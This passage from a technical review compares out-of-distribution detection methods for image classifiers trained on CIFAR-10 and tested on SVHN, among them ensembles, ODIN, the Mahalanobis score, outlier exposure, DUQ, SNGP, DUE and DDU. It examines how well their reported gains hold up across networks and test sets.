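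The gain flattens because adding networks reduces only one source of error. An ensemble's average prediction estimates the average over all the networks that the same training procedure could produce. The variance of this estimate is proportional to 1/M for M networks, so going from one network to five removes 80% of it, and going from five to 15 removes another 13 percentage points. A curve of the form a − b/M through the results for one and 15 networks gives 0.932, 0.937 and 0.941 for three, five and ten, close to the measurements, and levels off at about 0.945. This rough fit to five numbers suggests that a hundred networks would do little better than 15.

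The errors that remain after averaging are those the networks share. If nearly every network confidently classifies the same house number as a truck, the averaged prediction is also confident. Every network's prediction should be uncertain for a photograph that could show a cat or a dog, so the average should be too.

How much the networks disagree also depends on the data. In a toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes in a plane, van Amersfoort and colleagues found that the members of an ensemble all learned nearly the same diagonal boundary and were all confident far from the data. They suspect that CIFAR-10 is complex enough to allow more varied solutions. An ensemble of five networks took five times as long to train as one network (105 seconds per pass through the data, against 21) and needs five evaluations per test image.

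### Training on house numbers instead

The pair is easier for classifiers in the other direction. Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig (2020) tested both directions in *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks*, using Laplace approximations. This method trains one network as usual and then replaces the weights of its last layer with a Gaussian distribution centred on their trained values. The distribution is wide wherever changing the weights barely affects the training loss. Each image then gets a range of possible logits instead of a single set, and the prediction averages over that range.

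| Score | Trained on CIFAR-10, tested on SVHN | Trained on SVHN, tested on CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax, Hein and colleagues | 0.850 | 0.938 |
| Softmax, Liu and colleagues | 0.919 | 0.971 |
| Energy, Liu and colleagues | 0.910 | 0.982 |
| Laplace, Hobbhahn and colleagues | 0.933–0.939 | 0.984–0.987 |

The ranges in the last row cover four versions of the method, each averaged over five runs. Density models also do worse in the same direction, but their AUROC there is far below chance.

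Part of the reason is that digits are easier to classify than small photographs. The networks trained by Hein and colleagues misclassified 3.5% of the test images in SVHN and 8.9% in CIFAR-10, so a network trained on digits is unsure about fewer of its own test images, and fewer of them can be mistaken for unfamiliar ones.

Ambiguous photographs do not seem to be the whole explanation, though. In one version that Hobbhahn and colleagues tested, the SVHN network was more confident than the CIFAR-10 network on familiar images and less confident on unfamiliar ones. Mean confidence on the network's own test set was 0.986 for SVHN and 0.948 for CIFAR-10, a difference of 0.038. The difference on the unfamiliar set was slightly larger, at 0.050, with a mean confidence of 0.593 for the SVHN network on CIFAR-10 photographs and 0.643 for the CIFAR-10 network on house numbers.

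### ODIN

ODIN is an early attempt to widen the gap without retraining the classifier. In *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, Liang, Li and Srikant (2017) divided the logits by a temperature T, often 1,000, before applying the softmax, and adjusted each image slightly before scoring it.

At a high temperature, all ten probabilities are close to 0.1, and their tiny differences determine the ranking. The maximum probability then depends almost entirely on the average gap between the largest logit and the others. This gap is 9 for the blurred pet, with logits of 10, 9 and eight zeros, and 4 for the house number, with one logit of 4 and nine zeros. The pet now ranks as more familiar, because the close second-placed class accounts for only one of its nine gaps. Liang and colleagues show a real example, a photograph of a dog whose logit for "cat"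 is also high while the logits for unrelated classes are much lower.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024) attributes ODIN's success to going back from softmax scores to logits. This is only partly right, because the softmax ignores the overall level of the logits at any temperature. An image with logits of 4 and 0 would still get the same score as one with logits of 14 and 10.

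The adjustment to the image is

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon\,\text{sign}\left(\nabla_x \log p_{\max}(x)\right)$$

The gradient measures how the top probability changes with each pixel value, and the formula moves every value by a small step ε in the direction that raises that probability. The probability rises for both kinds of image, but Liang and colleagues found that it tends to rise more for CIFAR-10 images, whose gradients are usually larger.

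Liang and colleagues chose T and ε by trying ten temperatures and 21 step sizes on 1,000 held-out images from each OOD set and keeping the combination with the lowest FPR95 on that set. They report that the choice of OOD images for tuning seems unimportant, but tuning on SVHN images still uses information that the usual protocol forbids. *Generalized ODIN* (2020) therefore changed the search for ε so that it needs no OOD images.

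ODIN's results on this pair vary widely. Lee and colleagues reported that it raised the AUROC from 0.899 to 0.967 with a ResNet-34. Liu and colleagues found almost no change with another network, 0.920 against 0.919. Kaur, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Detecting OODs as datapoints with High Uncertainty*, obtained 0.939 with a ResNet-34. Its softmax results match those of Lee and colleagues to the last digit, so it was probably the same network. In their own detector, which combines several scores, they fixed ODIN's settings at T = 10 and ε = 0.005. If they used the same settings for ODIN alone, tuning may explain the difference between 0.939 and 0.967.

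With the ResNet-34 trained on SVHN and tested on CIFAR-10, ODIN lowered the AUROC from the plain softmax's 0.929 to 0.668, though it helped when CIFAR-10 was the training set. ODIN thus reversed the usual asymmetry between the two directions.

### The Mahalanobis score

Lee and colleagues set aside the class probabilities and measured how far an image's features lie from those of the training images. They passed the CIFAR-10 training images through a trained network, recorded the feature vector h that enters the last layer, and computed the mean vector μ of each class and one covariance matrix Σ shared by all classes. The uncertainty score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

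$$M(x) = \min_{c}\,(h - \mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(h - \mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each displacement relative to how much the training features vary in that direction. If their standard deviation is 0.1 in one direction and 2 in another, uncorrelated direction, a displacement of 1 adds 100 to the score in the first and 0.25 in the second. An image can therefore be far from every class even if one class has a much higher logit than the others.

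The justification for using Gaussians is that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance give class probabilities of exactly the softmax form. Other distributions also give this form, so the features of a softmax classifier need not be Gaussian. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to its nearest class mean was about as accurate as the softmax. This shows that the means describe the classes well, but not that the distances are right far from the means.

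They also added two refinements. One adjusts the image before scoring it, as in ODIN. The other computes a distance at many layers of the network and combines the distances in a weighted sum. All the results below are for a ResNet-34 trained on CIFAR-10:

| Score | AUROC on SVHN | House numbers rejected when 95% of photographs pass |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 0.899 | 32.5% |
| ODIN | 0.967 | 86.6% |
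| Mahalanobis, last features only | 0.939 | 54.5% |
| Mahalanobis with adjusted images | 0.983 | 92.3% |
| Mahalanobis with all layers | 0.984 | 91.5% |
| Mahalanobis with both | 0.991 | 96.4% |

The plain distance beats the softmax but not the tuned ODIN. Most of the improvement comes from the refinements, which have settings to choose. *Igeood* (2022) says the layer weights come from a logistic regression trained to tell in-distribution from OOD validation examples. This regression is a small supervised OOD detector, so the 0.991 is not directly comparable with the 0.939 of a score that used CIFAR-10 alone. Lee and colleagues say the method keeps its performance when tuned only on in-distribution samples, but the figures in the table do not test that claim.

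*Why is the Mahalanobis Distance Effective for Anomaly Detection?* (2020) compared the Mahalanobis score with a version that fits a single Gaussian to all the training features, regardless of class. This version detected OOD images about as well, which supports the view that the score does not depend on how confidently the network classifies an image.

Kaur and colleagues treat the Mahalanobis distance as a measure of epistemic uncertainty, and the softmax and ODIN scores as measures of aleatoric uncertainty. In a toy problem with two classes, the softmax flagged only unfamiliar points near the class boundary, while the Mahalanobis distance flagged only points far from both classes. On CIFAR-10 and SVHN, ODIN and the plain Mahalanobis distance each had an AUROC of 0.939 with the ResNet-34, and a detector that combined both kinds of score reached 0.969. The two kinds of score therefore seem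 to miss different SVHN images. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the combined detector also used two other scores and learned its weights from a small sample of OOD images.

### Training on outliers

Outlier exposure, introduced by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, trains the classifier on CIFAR-10 and a large collection of other images. The network still learns the labels of CIFAR-10 images, but it learns to give all ten classes the same probability on the other images. This is meant to make it unsure about kinds of images that were not in the collection, too.

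Liu and colleagues ran this method in 2020 with outliers from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection CIFAR-10 was drawn from. Ten more epochs of training raised the AUROC on SVHN from 0.919 to 0.986 and cut the FPR95 from 48.5% to 4.4%. The classification error on CIFAR-10 rose only from 5.16% to 5.32%. They also trained the energies directly, penalizing CIFAR-10 images with energy above −23 and outliers with energy below −5. This gave an AUROC of 0.994, although they trained each model only once.

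These results show that a standard network can separate the two sets almost completely, so a lack of capacity does not explain the lower scores of ordinary classifiers. The results are weaker evidence of how a classifier behaves when the outliers are unforeseen. Liu and colleagues report removing the images that also appear in CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 from the collection, but they mention no check for pictures of numbers.

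Detecting SVHN may not require training on realistic outliers. Hein and colleagues used artificial noise, made from random values and from training images with shuffled pixels, which they blurred and rescaled to full contrast. They filled half of each training batch with this noise and trained the network to give every class equal probability on it. The AUROC on SVHN rose from 0.850 to 0.978, and to 0.981 when they also searched around each noise image for the version that made the network most confident. Without this search, mean confidence on SVHN fell from 0.800 to 0.327.

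The same training made the network very good at detecting SVHN but no better at detecting CIFAR-100, whose photographs resemble those of CIFAR-10 but show other classes. The AUROC on CIFAR-100 went from 0.856 to 0.850, or to 0.852 with the search. Training on blurred noise may have helped with SVHN because blurred noise and house numbers share enough soft, low-detail structure.

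## Classifiers built to notice distance from the training data

The Mahalanobis score and the densities that Ding and colleagues fitted both depend on the network giving house numbers different features from photographs, and ordinary training doesn't require this. Four methods from 2020 and 2021 (DUQ, SNGP, DUE and DDU) were designed to make networks preserve such differences. Each passes a test image through a single network once, so it needs less computation at test time than an ensemble.

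### Feature collapse

A classifier's feature extractor turns an image into the vector that the last layer classifies. Feature collapse occurs when the extractor maps unfamiliar images to the same vectors as training images. No score computed from those vectors can then separate the two kinds of image.

In the DUQ paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues give a small example. Each input has two values, x₁ and x₂, both drawn from a standard Gaussian. The label is the sign of x₁, apart from a few random flips. The best possible classifier uses only x₁, so it gives the same output for (1, 1000) as for (1, 0), although no training example had an x₂ near 1000.

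Whether a detector should flag this input depends on what x₂ measures. An absurd value in a patient's blood test matters, but the surface temperature of a distant planet is probably irrelevant to the patient's diagnosis. The training labels don't show which case applies, because x₂ is unrelated to them in both. Forcing the network to represent x₂ anyway can make classification harder.

CIFAR-10 may encourage collapse because its classes are so varied. A network has to bring very different photographs of dogs close together in feature space, and may discard a lot of information in doing so. Van Amersfoort and colleagues suspect this but did not test it separately. Their DUE paper shows collapse in two dimensions, using an unconstrained network trained to separate two round clusters of points. The network squeezed the plane almost into a single line, and a point far from both clusters landed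 on top of one of them.

### The bi-Lipschitz constraint

The proposed remedy is to keep the distance between two feature vectors within fixed multiples of the distance between the two inputs:

$$L_1\,\|x - x'\| \;\le\; \|h(x) - h(x')\| \;\le\; L_2\,\|x - x'\|$$

h is the feature extractor, and L₁ and L₂ are positive constants. The upper bound makes the features smooth, so a small change in the image can't move them far, while the lower bound makes them sensitive enough that different images can't share a feature vector. A network that gives every image the same features satisfies only the upper bound. In the example above, (1, 0) and (1, 1000) are 1,000 apart, so with L₁ = 0.1 their features would have to be at least 100 apart.

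For images, it matters which distance the constraint preserves. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2020), who introduced SNGP in *Simple and Principled Uncertainty Estimation with Deterministic Deep Learning via Distance Awareness*, want a distance that reflects meaning. They argue that the two bounds together usually produce one, because the upper bound limits the response to meaningless pixel changes and the lower bound preserves the response to meaningful ones. But preserving pixel distance would not by itself put house numbers far from the training data, because their pixel values have roughly the same mean as CIFAR-10's and vary less.

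DUQ encourages the two bounds with a gradient penalty, an extra term in the training loss:

$$\lambda\left(\Big\|\nabla_x \sum_c K_c(x)\Big\|^2 - 1\right)^2$$

K_c is DUQ's score for class c, explained below, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. The length of the gradient measures how fast the summed scores can change as the image changes. The penalty grows if this rate is too high or too low. In a toy problem, penalising only high rates left DUQ confident far from the data.

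Van Amersfoort and colleagues call their explanation of why the penalty preserves sensitivity "speculative", because the penalty has no effect in directions at right angles to the gradient. In their example, a function that returns x₁ has a gradient of length 1 everywhere, so it incurs no penalty even though it ignores x₂.

SNGP uses spectral normalisation instead, in a residual network. Each block adds a correction g(x) to its input x and outputs x + g(x). Suppose g changes by at most α times as much as its input, with α below 1. If two inputs are 10 apart and α is 0.5, the corrections differ by at most 5, so the outputs are between 5 and 15 apart. In general, a block multiplies distances by a factor between 1 − α and 1 + α, and a chain of N blocks by a factor between (1 − α)ᴺ and (1 + α)ᴺ.

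To limit α, the training code estimates the spectral norm of each weight matrix, which is the most the matrix can stretch a vector. If the norm exceeds a limit c, the code scales the matrix down. For residual networks, Liu, Lin and colleagues prefer this to the gradient penalty, because forcing the gradient of x + g(x) to have length 1 can push g towards zero, so that the block just returns its input.

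The guarantee is loose even when its conditions hold. With 12 blocks and α = 0.5, the feature distance can be anywhere from 0.0002 to 130 times the input distance. In practice, the conditions often don't hold. For DUE, van Amersfoort and colleagues used a limit of about 3, the lowest that still allowed good accuracy. That limit permits the correction g(x) = −x, which makes a block output zero for every input, so the proof no longer gives a lower bound.

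Other layers weaken the guarantee too. Batch normalisation can stretch distances by a factor of up to about 12 in ordinary trained networks. SNGP normalises only the convolutions, whereas DUE also constrains the batch normalisation. The DUE paper lists downsampling as a limitation, because downsampling layers are not bi-Lipschitz. No continuous map from 3,072 dimensions to 640 features can give every input a different output, so the lower bound could hold at best on the much lower-dimensional set of natural images. Invertible networks avoid the problem, but van Amersfoort and colleagues could not get both good accuracy and good uncertainty from them on large image datasets.

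### DUQ measures distance to class centroids

DUQ, short for deterministic uncertainty quantification, replaces the softmax layer with one reference point per class, called a centroid. Its score for class c is

$$K_c(x) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|W_c f(x) - e_c\|^2}{2n\sigma^2}\right)$$

where f(x) is the feature vector, W_c a learned matrix, e_c the centroid, n the length of the centroid vector and σ a scale. For CIFAR-10, van Amersfoort and colleagues used n = 512 and σ = 0.1. If the transformed features differ from the centroid by 0.1 in every coordinate, the score is 0.61. If they differ by 0.3, it is 0.011.

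DUQ predicts the class with the highest score, and its uncertainty is high when that score is low. Unlike softmax probabilities, its ten scores can all be close to zero. Training pushes the score for the correct class towards 1 and the others towards 0, and each centroid is a moving average of the features of its class. This determines where training images land in feature space but not where other images land, so DUQ also needs the gradient penalty.

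On the test images, most CIFAR-10 scores were close to 1, while the SVHN scores were spread fairly evenly over the whole range. If the spread were exactly even, a tenth of the SVHN images would score above 0.9, so some of them still lie near a centroid.

DUQ doesn't separate the two kinds of uncertainty. Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty*, point out that an ambiguous image lies between two centroids, where the exponential makes both scores small. A photo of a pet that could be a cat or a dog can therefore get the same uncertainty as an image that resembles nothing in the training set.

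### SNGP and DUE use Gaussian processes

An ordinary last layer computes each logit as a weighted sum of the features, so its confidence depends on the distance from the boundary between classes, not from the training data. SNGP (spectral-normalized neural Gaussian process) replaces this layer with a Gaussian process, which is a probability distribution over functions. It treats the values of a function at two feature vectors h and h′ as correlated, with correlation

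$$k(h, h') = \exp\left(-\tfrac{1}{2}\|h - h'\|^2\right)$$

Without any data, the variance is 1 everywhere. One exact observation reduces the variance at distance d from it to 1 − e^(−d²), which is 0.22 at a distance of 0.5 and 0.98 at a distance of 2. The variance therefore stays close to 1 far from all training features. The model draws several sets of logits from the distribution and averages their softmax probabilities. Where the variance is high, the draws differ widely, so the average spreads over more classes.

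Liu, Lin and colleagues also justify this behaviour with a worst-case argument. If the labels of unfamiliar inputs are as unfavourable to the model as possible, the best strategy is to use the classifier's predictions on familiar inputs and give all classes equal probability on unfamiliar ones. To do this, a model has to estimate how likely an input is to be familiar, and they propose basing that estimate on distance from the training data.

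An exact Gaussian process would require inverting a matrix with a row and a column for each of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, and the computation grows with the cube of that number. SNGP approximates the process with random features. It passes the feature vector through 1,024 cosine functions whose frequencies and offsets are drawn at random once and then fixed. The dot product of the cosine outputs for h and h′ approximates k(h, h′). Only the weights on the cosines remain to be learned, and a Gaussian distribution over those weights gives the variance.

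In the DUE paper, van Amersfoort and colleagues show that because the approximation has a fixed number of weights, enough training data makes all of them nearly certain, and the variance shrinks even where there is no data. In a one-dimensional toy problem with a gap in the training data, SNGP was very uncertain inside the gap with 1,000 training points, but with a million points it was hardly more uncertain there than elsewhere.

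DUE (deterministic uncertainty estimation) instead represents the training set with inducing points, a small number of artificial points in feature space whose positions and values are adjusted during training. The uncertainty still returns to its starting level away from the data, and in the toy problem it was similar for both sizes of training set. Ten inducing points were enough for CIFAR-10. One pass through the training images took 107 seconds, compared with 103 for a standard network.

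Training a feature extractor together with a Gaussian process can itself encourage collapse, because the objective contains the term −½ log|K|, where K is the matrix of correlations between training points. For two points with correlation k and no noise, this term equals −½ ln(1 − k²), which is 0.14 at k = 0.5 and 1.96 at k = 0.99. The network can therefore improve the objective by moving the features of training points closer together, although its limited capacity keeps the term finite in practice. This argument applies only to training points, so it does not establish where the features of house numbers end up.

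### DDU fits a density afterwards

DDU (deep deterministic uncertainty) keeps the softmax layer. Mukhoti and colleagues trained an ordinary residual classifier with spectral normalisation, then fitted a Gaussian to each class's training features. The density of a new image's features is the sum of the ten Gaussian densities, weighted by class frequency, and a low density indicates an unfamiliar image. The method resembles the Mahalanobis score but gives each class its own covariance matrix. It also omits the image adjustments and the tuning on out-of-distribution images that gave the Mahalanobis score its best results.

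For images with high density, DDU uses softmax entropy to tell clear images from ambiguous ones. A blurred photo of a pet should have high density and high entropy, while a photo of a house number should have low density whatever its entropy.

Mukhoti and colleagues also made two smaller changes to the network. In standard residual networks, the shortcut that shrinks the image keeps only the top-left pixel of every two-by-two patch, so they averaged each patch instead. They replaced ReLU units with versions that let a small part of each negative value through.

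### What the comparisons on the pair isolate

The DUQ paper has the simplest controlled comparison, which tests DUQ with a ResNet-18 with and without a gradient penalty. The penalty raised the AUROC for distinguishing CIFAR-10 from SVHN from 0.861 to 0.927 and lowered classification accuracy from 94.2% to 93.2%. The paper chose the penalty's weight, λ, using only errors on held-out CIFAR-10 images, not SVHN.

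The architecture and output layer were the same in both runs, so this is good evidence that the penalty improves DUQ. It does not show that centroids are better than a softmax layer. Without the penalty, DUQ scored below the plain softmax network's 0.906, and with the penalty it scored only 0.021 above it. The penalty's effect also varies between datasets. For a model trained on FashionMNIST and tested on MNIST, a light penalty raised the AUROC from 0.948 to 0.955, but λ = 0.5, the value used for CIFAR-10, lowered it to 0.932.

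Liu, Lin and colleagues tested SNGP's two parts separately with a 28-layer Wide ResNet, a wider and more accurate network than the ResNet-18. They report the area under the precision–recall curve, which depends on the relative sizes of the test sets and isn't comparable with an AUROC. Averaged over ten runs, this area was 0.974 with spectral normalisation alone, 0.976 with the Gaussian-process layer alone and 0.990 with both. Each figure has a reported uncertainty of 0.01, so combining the parts gives a modest advantage.

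A toy problem with two crescent-shaped classes shows the same pattern more clearly. Liu, Padhy and colleagues (2022), in *A Simple Approach to Improve Single-Model Deep Uncertainty via Distance-Awareness*, found that either part alone left the network confident in some regions away from the data. The network had low confidence in those regions only when it used both parts.

The DUE paper compares the methods on one type of network, a Wide ResNet, with five runs each:

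| Method | Accuracy | AUROC on SVHN | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 96.2% | 0.932 | 0.008 |
| DUQ | 94.9% | 0.940 | 0.003 |
| SNGP | 96.0% | 0.940 | 0.006 |
| DUE | 95.6% | 0.958 | 0.005 |
| Ensemble of five | 96.6% | 0.967 | 0.005 |

DUQ and SNGP are within one standard error of the standard network. DUE's advantage of 0.026 is almost three times its own standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. The ensemble's lead of 0.009 over DUE could easily be noise.

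A plain softmax classifier had an AUROC of 0.906 in the DUQ paper and 0.932 in the DUE paper. This increase of 0.026 came from a larger network and a longer training schedule, without any special treatment of uncertainty, and is as large as DUE's gain over the softmax classifier in the DUE paper. DUE's 0.958 can't be compared directly with DUQ's original 0.927, because part of the difference comes from the underlying network.

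The same problem affects the comparison that van Amersfoort and colleagues offer as evidence for the constraint. They tested two older methods that combine a Gaussian process with a feature extractor:

| Method | VGG-19, no constraint | Wide ResNet, constraint |
|---|---|---|
| SV-DKL | 0.498 | 0.959 |
| GPDNN | 0.876 | 0.958 |

VGG-19 is an older network without residual connections, so the comparison changes the architecture and the constraint together. It doesn't include a Wide ResNet without spectral normalisation, which would help separate the two effects. SV-DKL's 0.498 is no better than chance, but GPDNN reached 0.876 with the same kind of backbone, so something specific to SV-DKL seems to have failed. The gain of 0.082 over GPDNN is no larger than a change of backbone alone can produce. Mukhoti and colleagues measured 0.858 for a plain softmax classifier with VGG-16, a close relative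 of VGG-19, and 0.944 with a Wide ResNet.

Mukhoti and colleagues also supply the missing case, though for DDU's density instead of a Gaussian process. These AUROCs are averages over 25 runs:

| Network | Spectral normalisation | Softmax entropy | Feature density |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet | No | 0.944 | 0.961 |
| Wide ResNet | Yes | 0.941 | 0.979 |
| VGG-16 | No | 0.858 | 0.893 |
| VGG-16 | Yes | 0.875 | 0.896 |

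Switching from entropy to density on the unconstrained Wide ResNet raises the AUROC by about 0.016. Adding spectral normalisation raises it by another 0.018, which nearly halves the number of wrongly ordered image pairs. This is the best evidence that the constraint helps distinguish CIFAR-10 from SVHN, although some of the gain may come from the two smaller changes to the network. With VGG-16, spectral normalisation barely changes the result for density. That fits the theory, because the lower bound depends on residual connections, which VGG-16 lacks.

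The same experiments weaken the case for DUQ and SNGP. With Wide ResNets, DUQ had an AUROC of 0.937 and SNGP 0.940, both slightly below the softmax baseline of 0.944, while DDU matched the 0.977 of an ensemble of five. DDU's advantage over softmax was 0.034 with the Wide ResNet but only 0.010 with a ResNet-50.

Mukhoti and colleagues conclude that residual connections probably matter more than spectral normalisation, because moving from VGG-16 to an unconstrained Wide ResNet raises the density's AUROC much more than adding the constraint does. But the Wide ResNet differs from VGG-16 in other ways too, and it is more accurate (96.0% against 93.6%). The DUE paper's comparison has the same flaw.

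None of these AUROCs measures collapse directly. If house numbers had the same features as some photographs, they would have the same densities. Complete separation of the densities would therefore rule out collapse, but overlap wouldn't prove it, because different feature vectors can have the same density. Mukhoti and colleagues suggest collapse as one reason why Postels and colleagues' 2020 feature-density method reached only 0.74 on the pair. The unconstrained Wide ResNet that Mukhoti and colleagues tested reached 0.961, so the missing constraint can't be the whole explanation.

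### Later evidence on the constraint

If preserving distances causes the improvement, a stronger constraint should generally lead to better detection, at least until it starts to harm the classifier. *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty* (2021) tested this across several single-network methods and found no strong correlation between the strength of the regularisation and either OOD detection or calibration (the agreement between a model's confidence and its accuracy). This counts against the simple account in which detection improves as the features preserve distance more faithfully, though a small amount of regularisation might still provide all the benefit.

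The study also reports that many of these methods are poorly calibrated when images change gradually, for instance through increasing corruption. Methods that rely on the distribution of features, including DDU, did badly. SNGP did better, which the study attributes to SNGP's use of the predicted class probabilities. A feature density can therefore separate SVHN from CIFAR-10 well without indicating how often the classifier is wrong on corrupted images.

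Spectral normalisation also had mixed effects when Mukhoti and colleagues trained Wide ResNets on CIFAR-100 instead of CIFAR-10. The feature density's AUROC on SVHN was 0.875 with and without it. The softmax entropy's AUROC, which had not improved for CIFAR-10, rose from 0.774 to 0.854. Feature collapse alone does not easily explain why spectral normalisation would help the softmax entropy but not the feature density.

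More recent work does not always require the constraint. *Probabilistic Skip Connections for Deterministic Uncertainty Quantification in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) treats spectral normalisation as optional and fits DDU's densities to intermediate layers. An earlier layer may retain the difference between house numbers and photographs even if the last layers discard it, in which case the network would not need retraining. *probly* (2026), which describes a software library for uncertainty methods, still gives the original explanation, that spectral normalisation and residual connections make DDU's feature map "approximately bi-Lipschitz".

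## Whether results on SVHN carry over to other test sets

Researchers call SVHN a far-OOD set for CIFAR-10 models because its house numbers look so unlike CIFAR-10 photographs. The usual near-OOD set is CIFAR-100, which has similar photographs from 100 other classes. The OpenOOD benchmark, for example, groups the two sets this way. If a high AUROC on SVHN reflects good uncertainty in general, the methods that score highest on SVHN should also score highest on CIFAR-100 and other test sets.

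The Laplace approximations that Hobbhahn and colleagues tested give a small example of how results on SVHN and CIFAR-100 can differ. One version, which averages over 1,000 sampled sets of logits, had an AUROC of 0.933 on SVHN and 0.889 on CIFAR-100. The paper proposes a formula that replaces the sampling and runs about 400 times faster. With the formula, the AUROC was almost unchanged on SVHN, at 0.934, but fell to 0.866 on CIFAR-100.

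### The same detectors on sixteen pairs

In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) compared detectors on a larger scale. They trained ResNet-34 classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN and tested them on seven image sets. After removing pairs that shared many classes, they had 16 pairs, each with a training set and an OOD set. Because they used no OOD images to choose settings, they ran ODIN at a temperature of 1,000 without adjusting the images, and computed the Mahalanobis score from one layer of the network.

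No method beat another on all 16 pairs. The Mahalanobis score beat ODIN on 12 of them. When the team repeated the experiment with a tenth of the training images, it beat ODIN on only three. These are the AUROCs for the models trained on CIFAR-10, averaged over three runs:

| OOD set | Softmax, all data | ODIN, all data | Mahalanobis, all data | Softmax, a tenth | ODIN, a tenth | Mahalanobis, a tenth |
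|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.867 | 0.856 | 0.897 | 0.778 | 0.790 | 0.727 |
| SVHN | 0.950 | 0.957 | 0.951 | 0.605 | 0.555 | 0.897 |
| CelebA | 0.743 | 0.676 | 0.760 | 0.754 | 0.750 | 0.659 |
| TinyImageNet | 0.900 | 0.904 | 0.931 | 0.747 | 0.776 | 0.809 |
| LSUN (scenes) | 0.932 | 0.941 | 0.949 | 0.812 | 0.848 | 0.820 |

With all the data, Mahalanobis wins on most pairs, but ODIN leads on SVHN by 0.006, which is too small a margin to mean much. With a tenth of the data, ODIN wins on most pairs, but Mahalanobis leads on SVHN by 0.342, which is large enough to matter. In both cases, someone who chose between the two methods by their results on CIFAR-10 and SVHN would have picked the one that does worse on most pairs.

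Tajwar and colleagues attributed the decline of the Mahalanobis score to its covariance matrix, which is hard to estimate from few images. They proposed a simpler distance that needs no covariance matrix. It averages an image's squared distance to 20 training images of each class and takes the smallest average. With a tenth of the data, it beat Mahalanobis on 10 of the 16 pairs. But their explanation does not fit SVHN, where the Mahalanobis score fell by only 0.054 and the simpler distance scored only 0.762.

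The table also shows that a far-OOD set is not always easier than a near one. CelebA's portraits contain none of CIFAR-10's classes, yet with all the training data every method did worse on them than on CIFAR-100. SVHN's difficulty depends on the classifier as well as its images. The plain softmax did much better on SVHN than on CIFAR-100 when trained on all the training images, but much worse when trained on a tenth of them.

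Like the rankings of methods, the best settings for a method do not transfer well between test sets. In another experiment, the team tuned ODIN and Mahalanobis on images from each OOD set. For Mahalanobis with all the data, the best step size for adjusting the images was 0.01 on SVHN, which raised the AUROC from 0.951 to 0.982, but zero on CIFAR-100. With a tenth of the data, tuning raised ODIN's AUROC from 0.555 to 0.935 on SVHN but only from 0.790 to 0.791 on CIFAR-100.

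Longer training can also improve accuracy without improving detection. Tajwar and colleagues trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 for 50 to 500 passes through the data. Its accuracy rose throughout, but its AUROC on SVHN seemed to fall after 200 passes. The AUROC also varied much more between runs than the accuracy did.

### Why no order can hold for every pair

Two toy datasets in the same paper show that poor tuning alone does not explain the disagreement. Each has two classes of points in a plane and a third group of OOD points. One score is the softmax score from a linear classifier, and the other is the distance to the nearest training point. Both methods classify every in-distribution test point correctly.

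In one dataset, the classes are tight clusters around (−10, −10) and (−2, −2), and the OOD points lie around (6.5, 6.5). The classifier's boundary runs roughly halfway between the clusters. The OOD points are on the same side as the second class but about three times as far from the boundary, so the classifier is more confident about them than about any familiar point, and the softmax score has an AUROC of 0. The OOD points are also about 12 units from the nearest cluster, so the distance score has an AUROC of 1.

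In the other dataset, the OOD points are around (0, 0), between the two classes. One class is a ring of nine points around (−5, −5) plus six stragglers near (−0.8, −0.8). The other is a ring of 15 points around (8, 8). The OOD points are closer to the boundary than any familiar point, so the softmax score has an AUROC of 1. But they are only about 1.1 units from the stragglers. Many familiar test points on the rings are farther than that from their nearest training point, because the rings are sparse and half of their points are held out for testing. The distance score therefore has an AUROC of 0.325.

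A different distance would have worked on the second dataset. If we average the distance over all training points of each class and take the smaller average, the AUROC is 1, since a few outlying points barely affect an average. If we average over both classes together, the AUROC is 0, because the OOD points lie in the middle. "Distance from the training data" can therefore mean several different scores, which can give opposite results.

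The examples prove that neither kind of score can be better on every pair. They do not show which of the two situations CIFAR-10 and SVHN resemble, because a real network computes distances on learned features, whose layout nobody can see in a plane.

### Changes in the network and its training

A ranking on SVHN may not even survive a change of network. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained three variants of a deep residual network on CIFAR-10 and applied seven scores to each. Some of the scores are familiar. The others are the largest logit, the distance to the nearest neighbours in feature space, and two versions of the local outlier factor, which compares how sparse an image's surroundings are with how sparse its neighbours' surroundings are. These are the percentages of SVHN images that each score rejects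 when 95% of CIFAR-10 images pass:

| Score | Variant 0 (accuracy 94.5%) | Variant 1 (93.6%) | Variant 2 (92.9%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours | 52.2 | **57.6** | 36.0 |
| Mahalanobis | **53.7** | 49.9 | 38.9 |
| Largest logit | 40.1 | 18.7 | 19.0 |
| Softmax | 34.3 | 27.6 | 17.2 |
| Local outlier factor, first version | 42.0 | 43.7 | **53.1** |
| Local outlier factor, second version | 43.2 | 50.4 | 49.0 |
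| Energy | 39.7 | 17.9 | 19.3 |

A different method did best on each variant, but which method did best also depends on the metric. By detection accuracy (the share of images on the correct side of the best threshold), nearest neighbours did best on variants 0 and 1, and Mahalanobis did best on variant 2.

On CIFAR-100, energy was the best method on variants 0 and 2 and came within 0.2 percentage points of the best on variant 1. Its rejection rate stayed between 38.6% and 46.0% on CIFAR-100 but fell from 39.7% to 17.9% on SVHN. With all three networks, energy rejected a smaller share of SVHN's house numbers than of CIFAR-100's photographs, although SVHN is supposed to be the easier test set.

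Retraining one network from different random starts had a similar effect. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 barely changed (92.7%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points). But on SVHN, the rejection rate of one version of the local outlier factor varied by 50 points between its best and worst runs, and the other version ranked anywhere from first to last among the seven scores. On CIFAR-100, by contrast, energy and the largest logit took the first two places in every run, and the softmax always came third.

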